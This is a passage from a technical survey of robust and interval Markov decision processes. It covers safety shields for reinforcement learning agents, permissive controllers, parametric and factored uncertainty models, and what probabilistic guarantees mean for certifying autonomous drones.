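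| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | out of memory | 86.8% | 80 GB | 3.4 GB |

The difference is larger when data are scarce. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the 2025 method gave a guarantee of 0.09% for the unicycle, a simple steered vehicle, while the factored method gave 26.8%.

Nazeri and colleagues also keep a positive upper bound for transitions that never appear in the data, which is the sound choice but causes a problem for tasks without a deadline. If the task is to stay safe forever, the intervals can allow a small chance of failure at every step, and the worst-case probability of staying safe is then zero. The 2026 paper includes a test that detects such tasks before the computation starts.

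Factoring shortens the description of each transition but does not reduce the number of cells, and the amount of data needed grows with that number. The planar robot has nine inputs, so taking 25,000 samples for each cell and input requires about 180 billion transitions, which a simulator can supply but test drives cannot. A full quadcopter model also includes orientation and rotation speeds, for a total of twelve coordinates. At 30 cells per coordinate, its grid would have about $5 \times 10^{17}$ cells.

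## Restricting a learning agent at run time

A robust controller prescribes one action in every state, even where several would be safe enough. The operator of a delivery drone may need to keep the chance of a crash below a limit, but otherwise care about speed or energy. The operator may not know in advance which route is faster. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, can find the faster route, but an unrestricted agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it.

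A shield limits the agent to certain choices at each step. The agent can still optimise its reward, or adapt when the rewards change, and the safety guarantee holds whichever of these choices it picks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) computes such a shield by formal verification, using only the part of the model that matters for safety. In Pac-Man, for instance, that part includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the remaining coins. On Pac-Man and a service-robot task, the shielded learner needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes than an unshielded one. However, the method requires exact transition probabilities for the safety-relevant part, which a learning agent rarely has.

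### Rationing risk

Some risk is usually acceptable, which makes it hard to say which actions are safe. Suppose a robot must cross two rooms with a crash probability of at most 0.05. In each room it can take a quick path, which ends in a crash with probability 0.04, or a slow path, which never does. Taking one quick path meets the requirement, but taking both raises the crash probability to $1 - 0.96^2 \approx 0.078$. A fixed list of permitted actions must therefore exclude the quick path in one of the rooms, but the safety requirement doesn't determine which.

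Classical shields, which rule out violations altogether, can be both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields cannot keep both strong guarantees when some probability of violation is acceptable.

### The violation budget

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) deal with the two-room problem using a shield for interval MDPs that tracks a violation budget, the probability of a violation that is still acceptable from the current state onwards. The budget starts at the designer's limit $p$.

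Before the agent acts, robust value iteration computes a bound $\beta(s)$ for every state. This is an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from there and nature picks the worst probabilities. It equals 1 once a violation has happened, and everywhere else it must satisfy

$$\beta(s) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A}\; \max_{p \in \Delta(s,a)} \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\,\beta(s').$$

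Iteration from below can stop too early to give a valid upper bound, but a program can check this inequality for all states in one more round.

In state $s$ with budget $y$, the agent chooses a probability $\rho(a)$ for each action, and a new budget $v_a(s')$ for each next state that the action might lead to. The shield permits the choice if

$$\sum_{a \in A} \rho(a) \max_{p \in \Delta(s,a)} \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\,v_a(s') \;\le\; y, \qquad \beta(s') \le v_a(s') \le 1.$$

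In words, the expected next budget must not exceed the current one, even under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow. The budget may rise after a bad outcome if it falls enough after good ones.

A violating state has $\beta = 1$, so its budget must be 1. If the agent could reach such states with probability above $p$, the expected budget would eventually exceed $p$, which the rule forbids. The agent also always has an allowed action, because the safest action with $v = \beta$ always passes the test.

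In the two-room example, a robot that takes the first quick path enters the second room with a budget of at most $0.01/0.96 \approx 0.0104$. It may then take the second quick path with probability 0.26. If it takes the slow path first, it keeps its budget of 0.05 and may take the second quick path with probability 1, so neither quick path needs to be permanently banned.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield restricts the agent little more than necessary. If $\beta$ is exact and lies below $p$ at the start, for every controller that is safe throughout the interval MDP, some permitted controller earns at least as much reward. When the shield uses a simplified model, such as Pac-Man without the coins, the proof needs an extra condition on how the simplified histories match the real ones. The method covers tasks whose violations show up after finitely many steps, such as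 "never crash", but not "eventually reach the goal".

### One step for the drone

Take the drone's original intervals and count a crash as the violation. The sorting method gives a worst-case crash probability of 0.5 from the off-course state, 0.40 on route $a$ and 0.25 on route $b$. The bound $\beta$ at the start is therefore 0.25. With a limit of 0.3, and with the next budgets set to $\beta$, the agent's options are:

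| Choice at the start | Worst-case expected next budget | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Always route $b$ | 0.25 | yes |
| Always route $a$ | 0.40 | no |
| Route $a$ with probability 1/3, otherwise $b$ | $\tfrac13 \times 0.40 + \tfrac23 \times 0.25 = 0.30$ | yes |

If route $a$ is faster, the agent can thus use it on a third of its flights. The limit of 0.3 then holds on average over the agent's random choices. When the agent randomly picks route $a$ for a flight, the worst-case risk of that flight is 0.40, which a regulator might not accept.

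An agent that always flies route $b$ has 0.05 of its budget to spare and can pass it to the off-course state. In the worst case, route $b$ leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and to the off-course state with probability 0.3, so the off-course budget $v$ can rise until $0.1 + 0.3v = 0.3$, which gives $v \approx 0.67$. If the off-course drone could also try a faster manoeuvre with a worst-case crash probability of 0.6, the shield would permit it.

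The program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested adds the same margin to $\beta$ at every next state, up to a maximum of 1, instead of searching for the best division of the budget. It makes this margin as large as the rule allows. For route $b$ the margin is about 0.056. The off-course budget is then only 0.56, and the 0.056 assigned to the goal is unused. The drone could therefore choose the fast manoeuvre only 56% of the time. This is safe, but the drone loses some of the freedom guaranteed by the optimality proof.

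If the limit were 0.2, no shield would exist, because even the safest choice has a worst-case risk of 0.25.

### Tests on unknown environments

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first learn Clopper–Pearson intervals from samples, then build the shield on the resulting interval MDP. With 95% confidence, every behaviour that the shield permits has a violation probability of at most $p$ in the true environment. This guarantee holds during and after training, but it does not cover sample collection, for which these experiments used a simulator.

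They tested two versions each of three environments:

- **Media streaming.** The agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. One version limits how often it may use a fast mode, and the other requires it to keep a randomly changing danger level low.
- **A grid world with bombs.** The agent has to avoid the bombs, or, in the other version, reach a medic within ten steps of touching one and stay there for another step.
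- **Pac-Man.** The agent collects coins and avoids a ghost, with or without a 10% chance of slipping. The coins alone have up to $2^{28}$ configurations, but the shield's model has only 4,624 states.

The experiments used 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. They compared robust shields with a shield built on point estimates and one built on the true probabilities.

The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Their rewards were low when samples were few, because the wide intervals ruled out many choices. As the number of samples grew, their rewards came close to those of the shield with the true probabilities. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, for instance in Pac-Man, but frequently broke the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. With too little data, as in slippery Pac-Man, no robust shield existed because the intervals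 were so wide that even the safest behaviour had a worst-case risk above the limit. In that case, a designer who needs the agent to start immediately gets only a warning from the method.

The measured safety rates are a rough check, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three runs. Ordinary Pac-Man allows a violation probability of 5%, but an agent with a violation probability of 10% would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about a fifth of the time.

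The reward lost by learning the model also has a proven bound, but the bound is loose. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, every distribution in the learned model is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation, and the safest behaviour beats the threshold by 0.1. The bound still allows a loss of about 27% of the range of possible total rewards. It shows that the loss disappears with enough data, but the experiments are a better guide to its size.

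### Permissive controllers

A permissive controller is a simpler restriction that gives each state a fixed set of permitted actions and keeps no budget. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute one that permits as many state-action pairs as possible. Every controller that picks one permitted action per state must meet the requirement for all probabilities within the intervals.

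In a small example, a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can move fast, reaching the goal directly with an estimated probability of 0.78, or take two medium-speed steps. If every probability may be off by 0.1, only the fast action qualifies. If the margin shrinks to 0.05, or the requirement drops to 0.6, the robot may use either.

For the drone with a crash limit of 0.3, a permissive controller would allow only route $b$, since it cannot limit route $a$ to a third of the flights. In the two rooms, it would have to ban one quick path permanently. But it is easy to inspect, and the agent needs no extra memory. The guarantee also holds if the agent changes how it chooses actions during a run, because in the worst case the agent and nature act as a single opponent, and memory does not help such an opponent when the objective concerns reaching a goal or a crash.

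The computation is a mixed-integer linear program with one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. The program can encode the worst case with one constraint per corner of each polytope or, by duality, with far fewer constraints. On the largest aircraft-collision model, duality cut the constraints from 2.8 million to 60,000 and the solving time from 145 to 4 seconds. Models with over 100,000 states took up to 15 seconds, but a vehicle model with only 567 states and a more complicated structure took over 40 minutes.

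Huynh and colleagues report that their controllers kept 97% to 99.9% of all state-action pairs. This sounds better than it is, because many states have a single action, which the controller has to keep. Among reachable states with a real choice, the share was:

| Task | Actions kept where there is a choice |
|---|---|
| Warehouse navigation | 99.9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 87–96% |
| Obstacle navigation | 32–67% |
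| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 32–35% |

They did not train an agent under these restrictions, so it is unknown how much reward the agent would lose. The number of permitted actions is a poor measure of this loss, because a controller could allow nearly every action and still ban the one that earns the reward.

For tasks that require reaching a goal, the published program can also give a value of 1 to a state in which the robot waits forever, as value iteration from above can, and so certify a controller that never reaches the goal. The version that limits the probability of a crash avoids this if it uses one constraint per corner. The shorter, dual form of that version has a different error as published: its constraints allow every state that is not a crash to have a crash probability of zero, so the program would permit every action, however dangerous. A designer who wants a shield against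 crashes should therefore use the corner form or correct the dual form first.

### Shields for learning from a fixed data set

Galesloot and colleagues apply shields to offline learning, where an agent learns from existing records and cannot try out actions. Their shield permits an action if an agent that takes it and then acts as safely as possible has a worst-case probability above $1-\theta$ of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. If no action meets this threshold, the shield permits those that come closest.

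Their experiments use 90% confidence that all the intervals are right. When they are right and the threshold is feasible, every permitted action leaves the agent with at least one safe enough way to continue. The agent does not have to take it, because the shield does not account for past risk, a choice Galesloot and colleagues made to keep the computation tractable. With $\theta = 0.05$, both quick paths in the two-room example would pass. In a row of 20 such rooms, an agent that always took the quick path would crash with probability 0.56, even though every action was permitted.

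The shield takes effect before deployment, while the program improves on the original controller, which produced the data. SPIBB, the main algorithm in the tests, copies the original controller wherever data are scarce, which is risky if that controller was unsafe. The shielded version first removes the original controller's unsafe actions.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times. With small data sets, shielding raised the reward. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs, at every size of data set. With large data sets, shielded and unshielded agents did about equally well. However, all four benchmarks give negative rewards for unsafe states, so a safer agent also tends to score higher. The results are therefore limited evidence about tasks where the dangerous action earns more reward,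 and Galesloot and colleagues warn that the shield may block actions with high rewards and a small risk.

### Shields that learn along with the agent

Brorholt and colleagues' agent begins with only the graph, without a data set or a simulator that can start in any state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the intervals and rebuilds the shield. The shield permits actions whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%, again without counting past risk.

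At first the intervals are so wide that no action qualifies, so the shield allows the actions that look least bad. It also cannot distinguish actions that are dangerous according to the data from actions the agent has hardly tried. An agent that always followed the shield would often settle on the first acceptable route and stop exploring. To prevent this, the agent takes a random action on 5% of its steps, whether or not the shield permits it.

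Those steps, together with an interval method that has no confidence level, mean that nothing is guaranteed at any finite time. What the method offers is an observed reduction in risk. During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many unsafe episodes in most environments as a shield built from the true probabilities. Two of the five environments show what the final controllers gave up:

| Environment | Restriction | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
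|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| | adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| | shield from true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| | adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. Roughly half of the lost reward is due to the safety requirement and would be lost even if the shield used the exact transition probabilities. The rest comes from uncertainty about those probabilities.

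The results depend heavily on the settings. At the crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the dangerous road, and the share of unsafe episodes went back to 40.1%. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, more than the nominal 5%, because the shield mostly used its fallback. Rebuilding the shield every 250 episodes raised this to 12.9%. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept steering it back there because the intervals along that route were the narrowest.

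### Optimising within one abstract action

In the abstractions that Riccardi and colleagues build, each action stands for a range of inputs around a central value, so the exact input is still open after the robust controller has fixed an action for every cell. Model predictive control picks that input while the system runs. At every time step, it finds the sequence of inputs within the permitted ranges that minimizes an objective function over the next few steps, then applies the first input.

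The planner's simplified model of the dynamics may be wrong, and the planner sometimes finds no solution. Neither affects the guarantee, since any input in the range is safe enough. The cost function can also change during operation without requiring a new abstraction.

Riccardi and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting. The cost combines distance from the goal with control effort, and a radius of zero means that each action has a single input:

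| System | Radius of the input range | Guaranteed success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Double integrator | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 |
| | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 |
| Steered car | 0 | 0.997 | 1,770.7 |
| | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 |
| | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 |

For the mountain car, which has to climb out of a valley with a weak engine, the cost falls by more than half and the guarantee by only 0.004. For the double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets, the cost falls by about 12% and the guarantee by ten percentage points. The steered car has two inputs, so it has two radii. Widening its ranges slightly beyond the best setting sharply lowers the guarantee and raises the cost, so a designer has to try several radii before choosing. Each planning step took about 7 seconds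 for the mountain car and about 5 for the steered car on a laptop, which is too slow for most real vehicles.

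## How much the worst-case view gives up, and which models recover it

The main objection to interval MDPs is that their guarantee can be far below the true worst case, because separate intervals allow combinations of probabilities that cannot occur.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a customer and back. An unknown wind value $w$, the same on both legs, lies between −0.3 and 0.3. A tailwind on one leg is a headwind on the other, so the flight out succeeds with probability $0.6 + w$ and the flight back with probability $0.6 - w$. The round trip succeeds with probability

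$$(0.6+w)(0.6-w) = 0.36 - w^2,$$

which is never below 0.27. An interval MDP contains only the information that each leg succeeds with a probability in [0.3, 0.9]. Nature can choose 0.3 for both legs, which amounts to a headwind in both directions, and the guarantee drops to 0.09. The best case is wrong too, at 0.81 instead of 0.36.

The loss can also lead to a worse decision. If a ground courier could make the delivery with probability 0.2, the robust controller would send the courier, even though flying is more likely to succeed in every possible wind.

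More precise wind measurements reduce the loss slowly. If $w$ is within $h$ of zero, the true worst case is $0.36 - h^2$, while the interval guarantee is $(0.6-h)^2$, or roughly $0.36 - 1.2h$ when $h$ is small. At $h = 0.01$, the two values are 0.3599 and 0.3481.

In this example, the interval guarantee is lower than the true worst case only when the shared unknown helps one leg and hurts the other. If $w$ stood for the condition of the battery, both legs might succeed with probability $0.6 + w$. The true worst case would then be $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, the same as the interval guarantee.

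### Limits on a whole distribution

Some richer models add a constraint within a single state and action. In the $L_1$-MDPs mentioned earlier, each state and action has a central distribution $\tilde p$ and a margin $d$, and nature may choose any distribution $p$ with

$$\sum_{s'} |p(s') - \tilde p(s')| \le d.$$

Sorting also solves this inner problem. Suilen and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds at most $d/2$ to the probability of the lowest-valued next state and takes the same amount from the highest-valued ones.

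Whether an $L_1$ margin improves on intervals depends on the task. Suppose an action has ten possible outcomes, five with value 1 and five with value 0, and each occurred 100 times in 1,000 samples. With 95% confidence for this one distribution, Clopper–Pearson intervals give a worst-case average of about 0.38. The usual $L_1$ margin gives 0.43 because it limits the total error across all ten estimates. But if a crash never occurred in the 1,000 samples, the intervals limit its probability to 0.006, while the $L_1$ margin allows 0.07.

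Neither model helps with the wind, since an $L_1$-MDP also treats the two legs separately.

### Links between actions and between states

An s-rectangular model can link the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state, such as two routes out of an airfield that may depend on the same crosswind. This helps only if the worst-case probabilities must be fixed before the action is known, as in the earlier example where the expected reward rose from 55 to 75.

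The wind on the round trip links two states, which is much harder to handle. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out in 2013 how the difficulty depends on these links. The table shows how hard it is to compute the worst-case value of one given controller, for discounted rewards and probabilities that stay fixed. It follows the summary by Suilen and colleagues. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

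| Links in nature's choices | Convex set | Best controller for a convex set | Non-convex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None between state-action pairs | polynomial | one fixed action per state | NP-hard |
| Between actions in one state | polynomial | may need random choices | NP-hard |
| Between different states | NP-hard | may need memory and random choices | NP-hard |

Interval MDPs and $L_1$-MDPs belong in the first row, under convex sets. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

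*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) considers the harder problem of deciding whether any controller can guarantee a given value when the transition probabilities lie in convex sets described by linear inequalities. If the probabilities for different state-action pairs are not linked, policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. If they are linked across actions in the same state, the paper proves only that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, which may still take exponential time.

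If the discount factor is part of the input, even the unlinked problem is at least as hard as solving parity games. This is true even for interval MDPs, because intervals of [0, 1] let nature pick the next state outright, as an opponent in a game would.

### Shared parameters

A parametric MDP expresses transition probabilities as formulas in shared unknowns, such as $0.6 + w$ and $0.6 - w$. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), a survey of such models without actions, explains that shared parameters create trade-offs because a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

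Even with a fixed controller, the exact worst case can be hard to find. Deciding whether some parameter values push the success probability past a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution, and the known algorithms for that can take exponential time. If the number of parameters is fixed, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so a single wind value is manageable.

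Splitthe parameter's range into smaller ranges, and part of the loss is recovered while still using ordinary intervals. If the wind lies between −0.3 and −0.1, the legs succeed with probabilities of at least 0.3 and 0.7, which guarantees 0.21 for the round trip. The range from −0.1 to 0.1 guarantees 0.25, and the range from 0.1 to 0.3 guarantees 0.21. The true wind lies in one of these ranges, so the overall guarantee is the lowest of the three, 0.21, compared with 0.09 without splitting. Six ranges raise it to 0.24. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters, and ten parameters with three ranges each already give 59,049.

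The formulas also help when the intervals come from data. Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) compute a confidence interval for each transition, then keep only the parameter values that agree with all of them. Suppose test flights give [0.65, 0.75] for the flight out and [0.42, 0.54] for the flight back. The first interval puts $w$ between 0.05 and 0.15, and the second puts it between 0.06 and 0.18, so $w$ must lie between 0.06 and 0.15. Putting this range back into the formulas narrows the intervals to [0.66, 0.75] and [0.45, 0.54].

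The guarantee for the round trip rises from 0.273 to 0.297, with the same confidence and no extra data. The narrowed intervals form an ordinary interval MDP, so the usual algorithms still apply. If the same wind value had to apply to both legs, the guarantee would be 0.3375, but finding a robust controller under that restriction is NP-hard in general.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval on the same 100,000 simulated runs per benchmark, with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the bounds on the value of the controller that is optimal in the true model:

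| Benchmark | States | Plain intervals | Narrowed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability) | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover (probability) | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game (reward) | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement (reward) | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

The rover's controller goes from having no guarantee to having one close to its true performance, and the running time rises only from 92 to 115 seconds. The plain intervals were already better than the simplest ones because they were computed from pooled data for transitions with identical formulas.

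The narrowing solves two linear programs for every distinct formula. On one benchmark with 185,209 formulas, it exceeded the two-hour limit. A faster variant, which narrows only the parameter ranges, took 11 minutes on that benchmark and gave a range of 25.4 to 31.7 instead of 13 to 110. On other benchmarks, the faster variant was worse than plain intervals.

### A list of candidate environments

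Sometimes the designer can list every possible environment. A multi-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. Nature picks one of them at the start and keeps it.

Suppose a robot has two attempts to leave a room with two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked. In an interval MDP, each door opens with a probability in [0, 1], so both doors are locked in the worst case and the guaranteed probability of success is 0. If the model instead lists the two possible environments, the robot can try the left door and then the right, and it is certain to succeed. This strategy requires the robot to remember its first attempt. Choosing a door by coin toss each time would succeed with probability 3/4.

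This kind of planning resembles planning with a hidden state, which here is the identity of the environment. Algorithms for partially observable MDPs therefore apply, but they are often slow. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a controller can reach its goal with probability 1 in every listed environment is PSPACE-complete, so the problem probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With only two environments, it can be solved in polynomial time.

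### Independent components

Factored models apply the idea behind factored abstractions of physical systems to any components that change independently, such as machines in a network, rather than only to coordinates. For example, ten machines that can each work or fail have 1,024 joint outcomes but only ten failure probabilities.

Delgado, Sanner and colleagues used this structure in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* to plan up to two orders of magnitude faster than methods that list every state. The main bottleneck was nonlinear optimisation, which the method needs because the probabilities nature chooses for different components are multiplied together.

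Multiplying the interval bounds avoids the nonlinear problem but lets in impossible distributions. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, give an example that fits two machines, which fail with probabilities $p$ in [0.2, 0.6] and $q$ in [0.1, 0.3]:

| Outcome | Interval from multiplied bounds | Distribution nature can choose |
|---|---|---|
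| Both fail | [0.02, 0.18] | 0.18 |
| Only the first fails | [0.14, 0.54] | 0.14 |
| Only the second fails | [0.04, 0.24] | 0.24 |
| Neither fails | [0.28, 0.72] | 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, the second machine fails with probability $0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42$, although its upper bound is 0.3.

The exact worst case always combines corners of the components' own sets, but there may be too many combinations to check. Schnitzer and colleagues instead use McCormick envelopes, a standard tool from nonlinear optimisation. Each product $h = pq$ becomes a separate unknown with four linear constraints. One of them follows from the fact that $(p - \underline p)(q - \underline q)$ cannot be negative:

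$$h \ge \underline p\, q + \underline q\, p - \underline p\,\underline q.$$

The inner problem then becomes a linear program of moderate size. On seven benchmarks, multiplied intervals gave results 8% to 36% worse than the exact worst case, while the envelopes matched it to the reported precision. In an aircraft benchmark, the exact guarantee of 0.73 took 42 minutes to compute. The envelopes gave the same value in 44 seconds, and multiplied intervals gave 0.65 in 6 seconds.

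Factoring also reduces the data needed, because every observed step provides a sample for each component. In the aircraft benchmark, ordinary interval learning took a million runs to reach a guarantee that factored learning reached after 100,000 with multiplied intervals and 60,000 with the envelopes. Most of the saving therefore comes from counting each component separately, and the rest from the better optimisation.

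All of this depends on the components being independent. If two machines share a power supply and each fails with probability 0.1, the probability that both fail may also be 0.1, whereas a factored model would give 0.01.

### Covering most environments instead of all

Another way to be less pessimistic is to leave out the rarest environments. This requires a probability distribution over environments, or at least a way to sample from it. For instance, a company might record the wind on many days and want a controller that works on most days.

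Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, use the scenario approach. They sample environments and search for a single controller with the best worst-case success probability $\lambda$ over the sample. The theory gives an upper bound on the share of all environments in which this controller's success probability is below $\lambda$. The bound is tighter if only a few of the sampled environments determined the controller.

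They tested this on a drone in uncertain wind, with 200 sampled environments and a confidence of 99.999%:

| Method | Success probability $\lambda$ | Limit on the share of environments below $\lambda$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP covering the samples | 0.065 | 100% | 4 minutes |
| One controller for all samples | 0.195 | 24.5% | 24 hours |
| A separate controller for each environment | 0.301 | 5.6% | 16 minutes |

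The interval MDP loses two-thirds of the success probability that the single controller achieves. Rickard and colleagues point out that the wind may push a drone into an obstacle on the left or on the right, but is unlikely to do both. The 100% limit in the first row is uninformative, but in their tests the interval controller's success probability fell below 0.065 in only 1.5% of new environments.

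The third method requires the wind parameters before each flight. Without them, a controller computed for one environment fell below 0.301 in 75% of the others.

The loss varies a lot between models. For two versions of a consensus protocol, in which computers must agree on a value, all three methods gave the same probability.

This kind of guarantee suits a company that flies on many different days. It is less suitable for someone whose drone always flies at one site, because that site may be among the 24.5% that the guarantee does not cover. The results also depend on the samples representing future conditions, whereas an interval guarantee does not depend on which environments are common.

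### Several controllers prepared in advance

If the environment is unknown but fixed, an agent can also start with several controllers and find out which works best. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, judge such a portfolio $\Pi$ by its regret:

$$\max_M \Big( \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi',M}(s_0) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_{\pi,M}(s_0) \Big).$$

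This criterion compares the best controller in the portfolio with the best possible controller for each environment $M$, and takes the largest shortfall. An environment that is hard for every controller therefore does not dominate the choice, whereas it can when one maximises the worst-case value.

In their introductory example, an actuator has an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. The operator can set a calibration $c$ to any multiple of 1/8, and the actuator succeeds with probability $1 - (p-c)^2$. Using only the setting 1/2 gives a regret of 1/4, because the slip level may be 0 or 1. Using the three settings 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the regret to 1/16, and using five evenly spaced settings reduces it to 1/64.

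For larger problems, their program divides the range of the parameters into 100 cells and computes the best controller for the middle of each. It then groups controllers with similar results and keeps one from each group. In a data-centre cooling problem, the estimated regret was 14.3 with one controller, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. Even 14.3 is less than 1% of the highest possible value in this problem, which is 2,080. These estimates are not guarantees, because they come from 1,000 sampled environments and may miss worse ones.

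The regret also doesn't account for the trial runs needed to find the best controller in the portfolio. In the cooling problem, after 10,000 trial runs, the selection method had identified the best of the ten controllers in only about half of the tests, though its choice was usually almost as good. That many trials may be practical in a data centre, but not with a drone that can crash.

Checking a portfolio's regret exactly is hard even for interval MDPs without loops. Regret compares several controllers in the same environment, and transition probabilities that hurt one controller may hurt another more, so the worst case can no longer be found by choosing the probabilities at each state separately.

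### The case for intervals

The interval guarantee holds whether or not the unknown probabilities depend on each other, as long as each lies within its interval. A richer model's guarantee may fail if the dependence it assumes is wrong. For example, if the wind turns between the two legs, the drone may face a headwind both ways. Its true success probability can then be 0.09, below the 0.27 that the parametric model guarantees.

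Data can reveal some of these mistakes. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) may find no parameter value that agrees with all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most 0.001 at the 99.9% confidence level, so it is strong evidence against them. However, wrong formulas can also fit the data, in which case the method does not detect the mistake.

Intervals also keep the computation simple, which few alternatives can do. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, if rewards may depend on the next state, the only uncertainty sets that allow a value equation like the robust Bellman equation are those in which nature chooses independently for each state, or for each state and action.

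If rewards do not depend on the next state, some sets that link states also work. In one known type, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, each of which can vary independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that replacing such a set with a suitable rectangular one changes neither the worst-case values nor the best controller. The shared distributions create no trade-offs because the version of each that is worst for one state is worst for every state that uses it, as with the worn battery. The wind creates a trade-off, so no value equation of this kind can recover its 0.27.

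A designer can therefore start with intervals and stop if the guarantee meets the requirement, since a correct model of the dependence could not lower the guarantee. If the guarantee is too low, a richer model is most likely to be worth the extra work when a shared unknown helps in one part of the task and hurts in another.

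## What the guarantee says about an autonomous system

Suppose a manufacturer certifies a drone with the claim "With 95% confidence, the drone reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.75."

### Two probabilities in one claim

The 0.75 is a lower bound on the probability that a flight succeeds, so even if the claim is true, up to a quarter of all flights may fail. Not every failure is a crash, because a drone that runs out of time over an empty field also fails a reach-avoid task. An operator who mainly fears crashes needs a separate upper bound on the probability of a crash.

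The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that turned test data into intervals. Chance events vary from flight to flight, but a wrong interval affects every flight of every drone that uses the controller. The operator should expect at most about 250 failures in 1,000 flights if the intervals are right, but the guarantee sets no limit if they are wrong.

The 95% is also not the probability that this particular claim is true. Suppose a company tests 100 drone designs, each with a true success probability of 0.6, and certifies any design whose computed guarantee reaches 0.75. On average, the procedure may certify up to five of them, all falsely. A regulator therefore needs to know how many designs the company tested, including the ones it dropped.

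### What the states leave out

The guarantee covers only events that the states can represent. If the model has no state for hitting a power line, widening the intervals on existing transitions does not add that risk. The designer can add a catch-all failure state and let every action reach it with a small probability. If that probability is at most 0.01 per step, a guarantee of 0.75 over ten steps drops to about $0.99^{10} \times 0.75 \approx 0.68$. The designer has to choose the 0.01 by judgement, because nobody can collect data on unforeseen hazards.

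The next state must also depend only on the current one. In the round trip in the wind, suppose the wind helps the outward leg on half of all days and the return leg on the other half. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 with the wind and 0.3 against it, so the true probability of completing the round trip is 0.27 every day. An operator who tests the two legs separately on random days sees a success rate of 60% for both. As the data accumulate, the intervals narrow around 0.6 and the guaranteed probability of completing the trip approaches 0.36, so a false guarantee looks more certain with more data.

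The problem would show up in records of complete round trips. The return leg would succeed only 45% of the time, because three-quarters of the drones that reach the customer had a tailwind on the way out and face a headwind on the way back.

Wider intervals help here. Under a dynamic nature, transition probabilities can depend on the whole history, so the guarantee holds for a system with hidden memory as long as every transition probability stays within its interval after every possible history. In this example, the intervals would have to stretch from 0.3 to 0.9. Confidence intervals around the average don't cover that range, however high the confidence level. If the drone can measure the wind, adding it to the state sacrifices less performance than widening the intervals.

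### Data from another environment

If the data came from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulated drone. Wider intervals can make it cover the real drone too, if the operator can limit how far the real probabilities differ from the simulated ones. With 500 simulated samples of each action, the drone's guarantee was 0.78. If each real probability may differ from the simulated one by up to 0.05, the operator can extend every interval by 0.05 at both ends, which lowers the guarantee to 0.73, too low for the manufacturer to claim 0.75.

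The calculation is easy, but the 0.05 is hard to justify without data from real flights. Perception is a good example of how large the difference can be.

### Perception errors as intervals

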